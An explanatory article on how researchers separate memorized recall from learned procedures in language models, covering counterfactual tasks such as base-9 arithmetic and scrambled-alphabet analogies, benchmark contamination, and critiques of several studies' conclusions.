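# Using Altered Tasks and Altered Training Data to Tell Memorized Recall from Learned Algorithms

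## What it means to recall an answer or to compute it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When it answers a question correctly, it may be retrieving the answer from its training text, or it may be computing the answer with a method that would work just as well on questions nobody has written down. The difference matters for predicting how the model will do on new questions, but a correct answer looks the same either way. To tell which happened, researchers change the rules of a familiar task, plant wrong answers in the training data, withhold examples, insert text and facts of their own, or trace an answer back to particular training documents.

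The program's core is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six open models trained this way. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and four of the others on about 22 trillion. About 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic, meaning generated by software. Two shorter stages followed. The first was more prediction on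 carefully chosen text. The second was post-training, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic verifier scores the results, and the parameters are adjusted to favor what succeeded.

The score depends only on the network's output. The text "48 plus 76 is" should continue with "124", and the network earns the same credit whether it has stored that sum or adds the numbers. If both numbers run from 10 to 99, there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs, or 4,095 if order makes no difference. A model with billions of parameters can easily store a table of that size, and a corpus of trillions of tokens may well contain most of the entries. A perfect score on two-digit addition therefore doesn't show that the model is adding.

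### Recall, heuristic and procedure

*Recall* is producing an answer by retrieving a stored item, or a close precedent, from training. A *procedure* is a computation that gives correct answers across a whole class of inputs, including inputs that never occurred in training. A *heuristic* is a partial rule that works on more inputs than a single stored item but fewer than a full procedure. For example, adding each column but forgetting the carry from the units is a heuristic for two-digit addition. It correctly gives 68 for 23 + 45 but wrongly gives 63 for 28 + 45, and it gets 4,455 of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers right. A tester who saw only the score of 55% could mistake the heuristic for a memorized table with 45% of its entries missing.

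What separates the three is their behavior when something changes.

| | New inputs | Changed rules | Missing training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Right on or near stored items, otherwise wrong | Gives the answer that was right under the old rules | Fails on whatever the experimenter removed |
| Heuristic | Right within its range, with patterned errors outside it | Right only where the partial rule still happens to hold | Survives if the remaining examples still support the partial rule |
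| Procedure | Right across the class | Right if the procedure extends to the new rules | Survives if enough examples remain to learn it from |

New inputs distinguish recall from computation most clearly. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a school multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12. The table has no answer for 13 × 12, but a system that can combine numbers by rule should have one. Failures under changed rules are harder to interpret, because a model that had learned only a flawless procedure for ordinary addition would fail to add in base 9, as would a model that had memorized sums.

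To illustrate tests that leave out training examples, Yetman cites a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts listed only moves, without the rules or a description of the board, yet the model made legal moves up to 99.99% of the time. When the researchers retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree and tested it on games from the whole tree, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time. Stored games cannot explain that result, but a large set of partial rules that together cover nearly every position could. The result is therefore evidence against recall, but it does not establish that the model learned a full procedure.

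Recall can also be approximate. Some critics of language models describe them as doing approximate retrieval, in which inputs with shared features are grouped into the same bucket and receive similar outputs. In Yetman's example, a translation program has stored "cat" and "kitten" with their French equivalents. Given the new word "kitty", it compares pairs of letters, finds that "kitten" is the best match, and returns *chaton*. Yetman regards the buckets as learned representations of the input, and so doesn't consider approximate retrieval a real alternative to the view that models process representations. It still poses a practical problem for experimenters, because retrieving a close precedent gradually becomes applying a heuristic as the buckets get wider, and there is no agreed boundary between the two.

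An early attempt to apply these ideas left much room for argument. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-3 some worked examples and then tested it on arithmetic. It scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three digits, about 25% on four and 9 to 10% on five. To check for recall, they searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems, written either with plus and equals signs or with the word "plus", and found 17 of them. They also noticed that many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, and concluded that the model was trying to compute.

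The search is decent evidence against a plain lookup table. It missed sums in spreadsheets, in column layout or in other wording, but exact recall could explain the score only if those formats held about ninety times as many of the test problems as the search found. The carrying errors are weaker evidence, because an answer that is ten too low could come from a botched procedure, from the carry-dropping heuristic, or from retrieving a neighboring sum (338 + 276 in place of 348 + 276). The steep fall in accuracy from two digits to four suggests that GPT-3 did not have column addition as a general procedure.

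### Other definitions in use

Terms in this field differ from paper to paper. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes memorization, comprehension and reasoning. Memorization there means reproducing a sequence of tokens from training almost exactly, an ability that typically survives only small changes of wording. This is narrower than recall, which also includes close precedents. Comprehension covers associations between tokens that hold up under paraphrase. One example asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option. Much of comprehension in this sense is heuristic, but some of it is recall of a fact in new words.

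Their definition of reasoning is the most demanding of the three. It is a search through intermediate steps, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. A procedure need not involve such a search. Two-digit addition always uses the same two columns, so a network that really adds has a procedure but does not reason in this sense. Nwadike and colleagues classify *grokking*, in which a network starts to succeed on unseen examples only after long training, as comprehension. Yet if what the network has learned by then works across the whole class of inputs, it is also a procedure. "The model only memorizes" and "the model does not reason" can therefore be quite different claims when they come from different studies.

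Some questions call for recall. The guide cites a test item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and neither a person nor a machine can derive a name from first principles. Recall is a problem only when a test is meant to measure something else.

Because a final answer doesn't show how a model reached it, Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to grade the intermediate steps that the model writes out. They accept that these steps may be after-the-fact rationalizations, so they propose altering a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes.

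### Contamination

All three kinds of prediction depend on knowing what the training data contained. The standard safeguard in machine learning is to set test questions aside before training, so that the model cannot answer them by recall. This safeguard fails when the training data includes test questions or close copies of them, a problem called *contamination*.

When the training data is a large part of the public web, nobody can read it all to check for test items. *K2-Horizon* lists three ways they can get in: web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from them, and public datasets that include the test portion of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The team searched for runs of eight matching tokens, scored each overlap, and removed 88,625 documents containing a total of 197,149 matches. More than four-fifths of the matches came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice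 exam, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The team acknowledges that the search will not find paraphrased or translated test items.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had already filtered the data, for semantic duplicates. These are training items that pose the same task as a test item, or supply the key to solving it, in different words. They found duplicates for at least 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, appeared in the data word for word, an error that the developers have since fixed. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

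The MBPP figure should be treated with caution. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several. Whether these count as contamination or as the ordinary material programmers learn from depends on how contamination is defined. The effect on scores is harder to dismiss. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models further on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were rewritten versions of questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short stories, and accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on *other* MuSR questions. Recall of single items cannot explain this gain, because those other questions had no duplicates in the data. In most of their experiments the gains did not carry over to related benchmarks, as would be expected if the models had learned a heuristic fitted to one benchmark. However, the related benchmark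 for MuSR was so hard for Olmo 3 that it scored near chance throughout, so any improvement would have been hard to detect.

Nwadike and colleagues use a separate term, task contamination, for when a model has been exposed to many questions of the same type as the test questions, but not to the test questions themselves. A model exposed to only three school word problems may have to work out the fourth, while one exposed to ten thousand can answer the next out of habit.

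Developers have known for years that benchmark questions end up in training data, but they have not been able to prevent it. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such questions from GPT-3's training data, but they discovered too late that a bug had left some in, and retraining the model was too expensive. Later, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gave contamination as a reason for dropping that benchmark, a leading test of software repair. Every frontier model the company examined could reproduce either the original human-written fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for certain tasks.

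### What correct answers cannot prove

Even if the training data were perfectly clean, behavior alone could not prove that a procedure produced a set of correct answers, because any finite set could come from a large enough table. The best-known version of this argument is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The paper describes a machine built to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by teletype and tries to tell machine from person. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so programmers with unlimited patience could list all those in which one party's replies are sensible. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as a person but has, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster".

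Block knew that the machine was absurdly large. He roughly estimated that an hour of conversation would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was challenging a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a merely possible machine is enough to refute. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber took up the physical question in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He explained in a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that under the laws of physics a memorizing machine could last no more than a few seconds in a Turing test. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) attributes the difficulty to the table's size, which grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

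Experiments fall between Block's point and Shieber's. A model could plausibly have memorized a table of all two-digit sums. Ten-digit addition has 8.1 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs, over three million times the number of tokens in a 22-trillion-token corpus, so a model that reliably gets random ten-digit sums right is not looking them up. Choosing the questions at random makes this evidence much stronger. A table that held 99% of all the pairs, and failed on the rest, would get through 2,000 random questions without an error about twice in a billion attempts. This is not proof, since a table could always happen to hold the right entries, or a heuristic could happen to work on every question in the test. But an experiment can produce results that one explanation fits easily and its rivals fit only by coincidence.

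### Where an experimenter can intervene

The test task is the easiest thing to alter, because anyone who can question a model can change the numbers, the wording or the rules without needing to know how its developers built it.

Changing the training data takes more work than changing the task, because someone then has to train a model on the result, so researchers often use small models or briefly train an existing one further. But they then know what differs between the models they compare. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, object that most work on memorization starts from finished models, where the effects of architecture, data and training method are hard to separate. They keep the data fixed and vary the training objective, adding a term that rewards confident prediction of the training text. As they increased the term's weight, accuracy rose on benchmark questions they had inserted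 into training and stayed about level on questions they had held out.

Finally, a researcher with a record of the training data can look up whether it contained a question, or something close to it, and how often. Few developers publish such a record. The makers of K2-Horizon released 21.6 terabytes of training data, and Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 for their main experiments because its data is open. When the data is closed, outsiders have to infer whether it contained a question from what the model can reproduce.

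## Changing the rules of a familiar task

Adding in base 9 uses the same column method as adding in base 10, but nearly all the sums in print are in base 10. Accuracy should therefore be far lower in base 9 if a model has memorized sums, but about the same if it adds by a general method. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, turned this idea into a general test and applied it to 11 tasks. Other researchers have since tried it with permuted alphabets and esoteric programming languages.

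### One function, two sets of conditions

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f_w, which maps an input x to an output y under conditions w. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. The *default task* uses the conditions that hold in most of the text where the task appears, and the *counterfactual task* keeps f but changes w. The prompt states the question and the conditions, and the model's answer, h(f, w, x), is the output to which it assigns the highest probability given both. The researchers compare h(f, w, x) with the correct value f_w(x) under both the default and the changed conditions. An ordinary benchmark keeps w fixed and relies on x being new, so its results can easily become unreliable if test questions appear in the training data.

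The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the column to its right. In the units column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. We can check the answer by converting to base 10, where the two numbers are 25 and 56 and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9.

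Suppose the model answers "89". This is the base-10 answer and can't be a base-9 number, because base 9 has no digit 9. The instruction about the base therefore had no effect on the result. But a flawless base-10 procedure would also give 89, so the answer doesn't prove recall. The wrong answers 80 and 108 would be more revealing, because either would suggest a computation that went wrong. Dropping the carry from the units gives 80, while adding the two numbers as if they were in base 10 and then converting the total to base 9 gives 108. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these three wrong answers.

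A model might also fail because it didn't understand the changed conditions. To detect this, Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*, an easier question whose correct answer differs between the two sets of conditions. For arithmetic, they asked which number follows a given one. For example, 18 is followed by 19 in base 10 but by 20 in base 9. They used 200 numbers for each base. Half ended in the base's highest digit, so the next number needed a carry, and half ended in 0, so it didn't. A model that kept counting in base 10 would still be right on the numbers ending in 0, so a score of 50% on the base-9 check amounts to no comprehension.

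### What four models of 2023 scored

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. Each received 1,000 two-digit sums per base, once with a request for the answer alone and once with the added phrase "Let's think step by step." The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
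|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Direct | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 | Step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Direct | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Step by step | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Claude 1.3 | Direct | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude 1.3 | Step by step | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| PaLM-2 | Direct | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |
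| PaLM-2 | Step by step | 1.1 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Judged by their base-10 scores alone, all four models seem competent at two-digit addition. The comprehension check shows that their failures in other bases were of different kinds. On the base-9 check, GPT-4 scored 90.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 77.0%, so both could usually count in base 9 even though they could rarely add in it. PaLM-2 scored 53.5% and Claude 47.5%, about what a model would score if it kept counting in base 10. Their near-zero scores on base-9 addition may therefore show only that they misunderstood the instruction to use base 9.

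GPT-4 had the best comprehension scores overall, so its results on the rest of the suite are the most informative. The results below come from step-by-step prompts, except for program writing, where the researchers used only direct prompts.

| Task | What changed | Default (%) | Changed (%) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 to base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
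| Writing a program | The same | 82.5 | 40.5 | As above |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76.0 | 66–70 | 95–100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Giving coordinates of objects in a room | Compass directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98.0 | 9–71 | 100 |
| Drawing an object in code | Flipped or rotated | 86.0 | 47–52 | 87–99 |
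| Fingering guitar chords | One or two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10–26 | 100 |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | C major to 20 other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 did worse under the changed conditions in every row, but the size of the drop varied widely. Its score fell by 6 to 10 points when the word order changed. On chess it fell to about the level of coin-flipping, although it could identify where the knights and bishops now stood. In three of the rotated or shuffled rooms it scored 9 to 13%, below the 17% or so expected from random placement, so it was consistently making the same kinds of mistake. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' ability depends at least partly on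 behavior tied to the default conditions. They also see a sign of some transferable skill, because most scores under the changed conditions were above chance.

### Are the two versions equally hard?

A gap in scores between the two versions is a sign of recall only if they are equally difficult. Wu and colleagues tried to match them but accept that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and base-9 sums have more digits on average. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The melody task has a similar problem. A musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in C major and then transpose it, and the extra step could lower the score even if both steps are sound. Wu and colleagues answer that depending on this two-step route may itself be a sign of over-reliance on the familiar key. That is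 fair, but a model that recalls a tune and transposes it correctly is also using a procedure, with recall supplying only the starting point.

The researchers also selected sums differently across bases. For bases other than 10, they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. In bases 8 and 9 this removes every sum without a carry, whereas about 24% of random two-digit sums in base 10 have none, so the base-10 set was somewhat easier. This hardly matters for GPT-4, which got all 1,000 base-10 sums right under direct prompting, including those with carries.

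Comparing bases other than 10 with one another controls for difficulty better than comparing them with base 10. Bases 8 and 9 are about equally hard, yet GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9 when it answered directly. Base 16 should be harder than base 11, since its table of single-digit sums has 256 entries rather than 121, but GPT-4 did much better in base 16. All four models, answering directly, did better in both base 8 and base 16, which are common in computing, than in either base 9 or base 11, which are not. Wu and colleagues call this "a memorization-like effect". How often particular numbers appear in training text also affects accuracy.

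This comparison is the strongest evidence in the arithmetic results, because difficulty can't explain it. But it shows an effect of familiarity, not specifically of recall, because exposure to base 8 gives a model both more sums to store and more practice at the procedure. A complete table of two-digit sums in base 8 would have 3,136 entries, and outsiders cannot check how many of them were in GPT-4's training data.

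When GPT-4 had to work step by step, its accuracy in base 8 dropped from 82.3% to 60.2%, and PaLM-2's accuracy in base 10 dropped from 98.7% to 82.2%. These drops favor memorized recall, though Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for such cases. The model may take the request for steps as a sign that an easy question is hard, and overthink it. Or it may have memorized which answer goes with which input without being able to derive it, so that writing out the derivation introduces errors.

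They also interpret GPT-4's results on longer numbers as evidence of memorization. With step-by-step prompts, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9 and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16 when the numbers went from two digits to four. They reason that extra digits should make little difference to memorized answers but should hurt a model that has to compute.

The scores can be explained another way. If a model makes errors independently in each column, its accuracy on four-digit numbers should be roughly the square of its accuracy on two-digit numbers. For base 9 this predicts 14.9%, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored, though in the other four bases accuracy fell faster than predicted. An unreliable procedure would therefore lose accuracy steeply in base 9 as the numbers get longer, and a well-practiced one would hold up better in base 10, even if the model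 had memorized no table. A memorized table is also a poor explanation for the 83.4%, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers.

Worked examples narrowed the gap considerably. The researchers put up to 16 solved sums in the prompt, each with its carries explained, and GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums changed as follows.

| Examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
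|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

A single example nearly closed the gap in base 8 but lowered the scores in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because both use letters as digits. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap of 11 to 13 points remained in the other three bases after 16 examples and that the gains were leveling off. The size of the gains is just as important, because 16 solved sums cannot have supplied the answers to a random thousand of the 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9. GPT-4 must have been able to follow a column method, at least after being shown one, so its score of 38.6% without examples understated what it could do.

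### Is the changed version really unfamiliar?

A model can do well on a changed task because that version was also in its training data, so a small gap does not prove that the model learned a general procedure. Wu and colleagues did not try to find conditions absent from the training data, and they could not have checked whether a condition was absent, because all four models were closed. They expect that the web contains rotated drawings of many of the objects they used. If so, the gap for unseen conditions is larger than the one they measured.

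The compass task shows that it can be unclear which version of a task is the default. Its default makes north the direction (0, −1), because many image libraries count rows from the top of the screen down. Other plotting tools put larger values higher up, so swapping north and south produces another common convention. GPT-4 scored 71% on that version, its best result on any altered version of the task. PaLM-2 scored 95%, compared with 84% on the supposed default. Similarly, GPT-4's best score on a retuned guitar was for drop-D, a popular alternative tuning.

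Some altered tasks can also be solved by converting them back to the familiar version. In the logic task, the researchers altered the premises by replacing words. If a model had memorized an argument about dogs, and the altered version was about headphones, it could swap the word back and reuse the old conclusion. The researchers suspect that this helps explain GPT-4's high score of 82.7% on false premises. The list-indexing task is harder to convert back, because subtracting 1 from every position works for lists but gives wrong results for Python's dictionaries, whose keys did not change.

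The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, so we cannot work out how much a model recalls from the size of a gap alone, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that we can. On most tasks, models that did better under default conditions also did better under changed ones, and the same kinds of question were easier under both. They take this as evidence of skill that carries over, and write that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum". The arithmetic results fit this view, since GPT-4 could have stored many base-10 sums while also having a well-practiced base-10 procedure and a much less reliable version of it for base 9.

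### Other bases on newer models

Newer systems have replaced all four of these models, so the 2023 scores are weak evidence of what models can do today. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reused the changed-base arithmetic questions to test later models. On the final answers, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 82.7, its o4-mini 80.9 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4.

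The 82.7 and GPT-4's 38.6% measure different things. Yang and colleagues recast each question as a chain of causes and effects and gave the models the correct results of the earlier stages before asking for the last one. They graded with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's proposed items that are correct with the share of correct items that it found. They reported no base-10 score and did not separate base 9 from base 16. Their results therefore cannot show whether the gap has closed.

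A high score on the 2023 questions would also be weaker evidence today that a model has learned a procedure. Wu and colleagues published their arithmetic questions with the models' responses, so later training data may well include them.

### Keeping the reasoning and changing the names

Familiar content can help a model even when the rules stay the same. In a separate analysis of 1,204 logic problems, Wu and colleagues found that all four models were right more often when they judged more of the premises true, although a premise's truth doesn't affect what follows from it. The analysis compared different problems, which may also have differed in difficulty.

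In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (September 2026) removed most of that difference by building factual and fictitious texts from the same templates. They started with 100 short documents on well-known subjects, mostly the openings of Wikipedia articles, and marked every name, place, date and number that could change. They then replaced these with invented ones under rules that kept the text coherent. For example, if the original reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new figures also had to add up. Events had to stay in order, and lifespans had to be plausible. Each document had 12 questions and ten fictitious versions, for a total of 12,000 questions about fictitious texts. An AI model drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked the drafts and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

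All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, a statistically significant drop for every model. The largest drop on any one type of question was 15.7 points, for a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on questions that required inferences other than arithmetic or dates. Across all questions, the drops were smaller, from 1.3 to 5.3 points. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means it made 1.8 times as many errors.

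More reasoning effort did not remove the gap. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, had a gap of 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 points at both medium and high effort, though the differences between these gaps could be due to chance.

The paired design also lets researchers test for recall directly, by checking whether a model that gets a fictitious question wrong gave the answer that was correct in the real document. Only 1.0 to 3.2% of errors on reasoning questions were of this kind, depending on the model. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps in some way more complicated than recalling the answer.

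This evidence against recall is weaker than it looks. "27 + 62" looks the same in base 9 as in base 10, so the question might still prompt a model to recall 89. A document about an invented space program, with invented astronauts and launch dates, contains little that would prompt it to recall facts about Apollo. A model that answered the factual questions from memory would have nothing to recall for the fictitious ones, and would fail without ever repeating a real answer. The low rate of real answers rules out one kind of error but does not show how many of the factual questions the models answered from memory.

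Tighidet and colleagues came closer to testing this when they also replaced only some of the details, chosen at random. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose toward half, then partly recovered as the researchers replaced the rest. This pattern is expected if the remaining real names lead the model to recall facts that contradict the text, but a passage that mixes real and invented history may also be harder to follow.

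The templates keep the text structure and the steps needed to answer the same, but language models tend to split an unfamiliar name into more tokens than a famous one, and the unfamiliar name may be harder to track over a long passage. Part of the gap could come from these differences rather than from stored facts.

### Contrary rules after reinforcement learning

Unlike MemoReason, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules, this time for models post-trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Such training might favor methods over stored answers. The researchers used it to train two open models, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

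They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite a subset of their test problems. Gemini identified a mathematical rule the problem depended on, replaced it with a contrary rule stated in the text, and worked out a new answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% on the ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

One rewritten problem told the model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing, and asked for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under that rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6, the denominator is −2, and the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, as usual, and got 1. Another problem told the model to count a number's divisors by adding certain terms that the real rule multiplies. The model factored 12 correctly but multiplied the terms and answered 6 instead of 5.

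Chen and colleagues call the first of these failures "definitive evidence" that the model recites knowledge and does not reason. But to get 1, the model had to substitute x = 0, work out both lines and divide, so it correctly carried out the ordinary procedure on an expression whose value it had probably never stored. Its mistake was to keep using a rule it had been told to give up. That is a real weakness, but a different one from having memorized the answer, and we cannot work out from the total score of 41.2% how many errors were of each kind.

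The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. Three doctoral students reviewed 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so badly posed problems are too few to explain a loss of 28 to 34 points. However, their criteria did not include whether Gemini's answers were correct, and at least one published example contains an error: it defines speed as time divided by distance but gives the answer as 1/60 km/h instead of 1/60 hours per kilometer. The study also had no comprehension check and did not ensure that the new rules were as easy to apply as the old ones.

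The results also don't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because Chen and colleagues did not report how the two models did on the rewritten problems before that training. The models may have wrongly applied the usual rules just as often beforehand, or more often.

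## Two disputes over what failure on an altered task shows

Altering a task usually does more than make it unfamiliar. A puzzle in an invented alphabet also requires the solver to keep track of each letter's new position, and a program that takes one line of Python may take thousands of characters in an obscure language. These are *auxiliary demands*, steps that a test requires but that are not part of the ability it is meant to measure. In each of the two disputes below, researchers first interpreted a failure as the lack of a general ability, and later experiments suggested a narrower explanation.

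### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave problems of this kind to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it without any training on the task.

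Web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, however, and every language model has seen the alphabet in its usual order many times. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2024) therefore put a made-up alphabet in the prompt, so that knowing the usual order would not help. Its first ten letters were x y l k w b f z t n, the next eight were j r q a h v g m, and the last eight were also out of order. They also increased the step from one letter to two. With these changes, x y l k becomes x y l b, because b is two places after k, and t n j r becomes t n j a by the same rule.

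Hodel and West used six types of problem, with 50 examples of each. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of them: extending a sequence, moving its last letter forward, moving its first letter back, and repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. On the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting the letters, it did about as well as on the original puzzles. By contrast, 121 students at the University of Washington did well on all the altered problems. Hodel and West concluded that the training data explained GPT-3's results, and that it succeeded only on simple problems in the standard alphabet that it had probably seen.

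Their results also suggest a narrower explanation. In the two types that GPT-3 could still do, every letter of the answer already appears in the question, as they point out themselves. The other four require a solver to fetch a new letter from the scrambled list. GPT-3 also did worse on most types when the alphabet was the ordinary one and only the step had changed, so the unfamiliar order cannot account for the whole drop. (Two-step puzzles may be rarer on the web too, which leaves room for memorization.)

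Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, using seven different alphabets at each level, and in another version replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as more letters were moved, and worst with symbols. The gap was smaller on harder problems. When the second string differed from the first in an additional way, such as running backward, people scored 35.8% and GPT-4 27.1%.

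### Was counting the obstacle?

The original team, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), answered Hodel and West and an earlier report by Lewis and Mitchell in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions, which means counting along a list. Language models were known to count badly, so a model might correctly infer that the last letter moves forward two places and still give the wrong letter.

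To test this, they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one problem, q a h v changed to q a h m, and the question was what k w b f should become. Without being told to use code or that positions mattered, GPT-4 wrote a few lines of Python to look up each letter's position, counting from 0. The positions were 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. GPT-4 wrote that only the last number had changed, by two, and used code again to find the letter two places after f. Its answer, k w b t, was correct.

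When GPT-4 could use code, it solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two, which was not significantly different from the people Webb and colleagues tested online. Without code, it did significantly worse than people. Hodel and West had published their problems before this GPT-4's training data ended, so the researchers also checked for contamination. With code, GPT-4 got nearly the same results on a second scrambled alphabet. An older GPT-4, whose training data ended before the problems appeared, did about as badly without code as the newer one.

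Some of the remaining errors were reasonable answers to an ambiguous question. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters by the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Applied to h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid rule of this kind. It missed all 20 problems that involved repairing a sequence, but on 16 of them its answer fit an alternative rule.

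The comparison does not isolate the effect of code, because the version without code had to give its answer alone, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement could have come from writing out the reasoning. The best evidence for counting in particular comes from ten problems that extended a sequence by a step of two. GPT-4 got nine of them wrong, each time treating the step as one without using code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the step with code and got the answer right. This comparison holds written reasoning roughly constant, but it rests on only ten problems, and GPT-4 itself determined when to use code.

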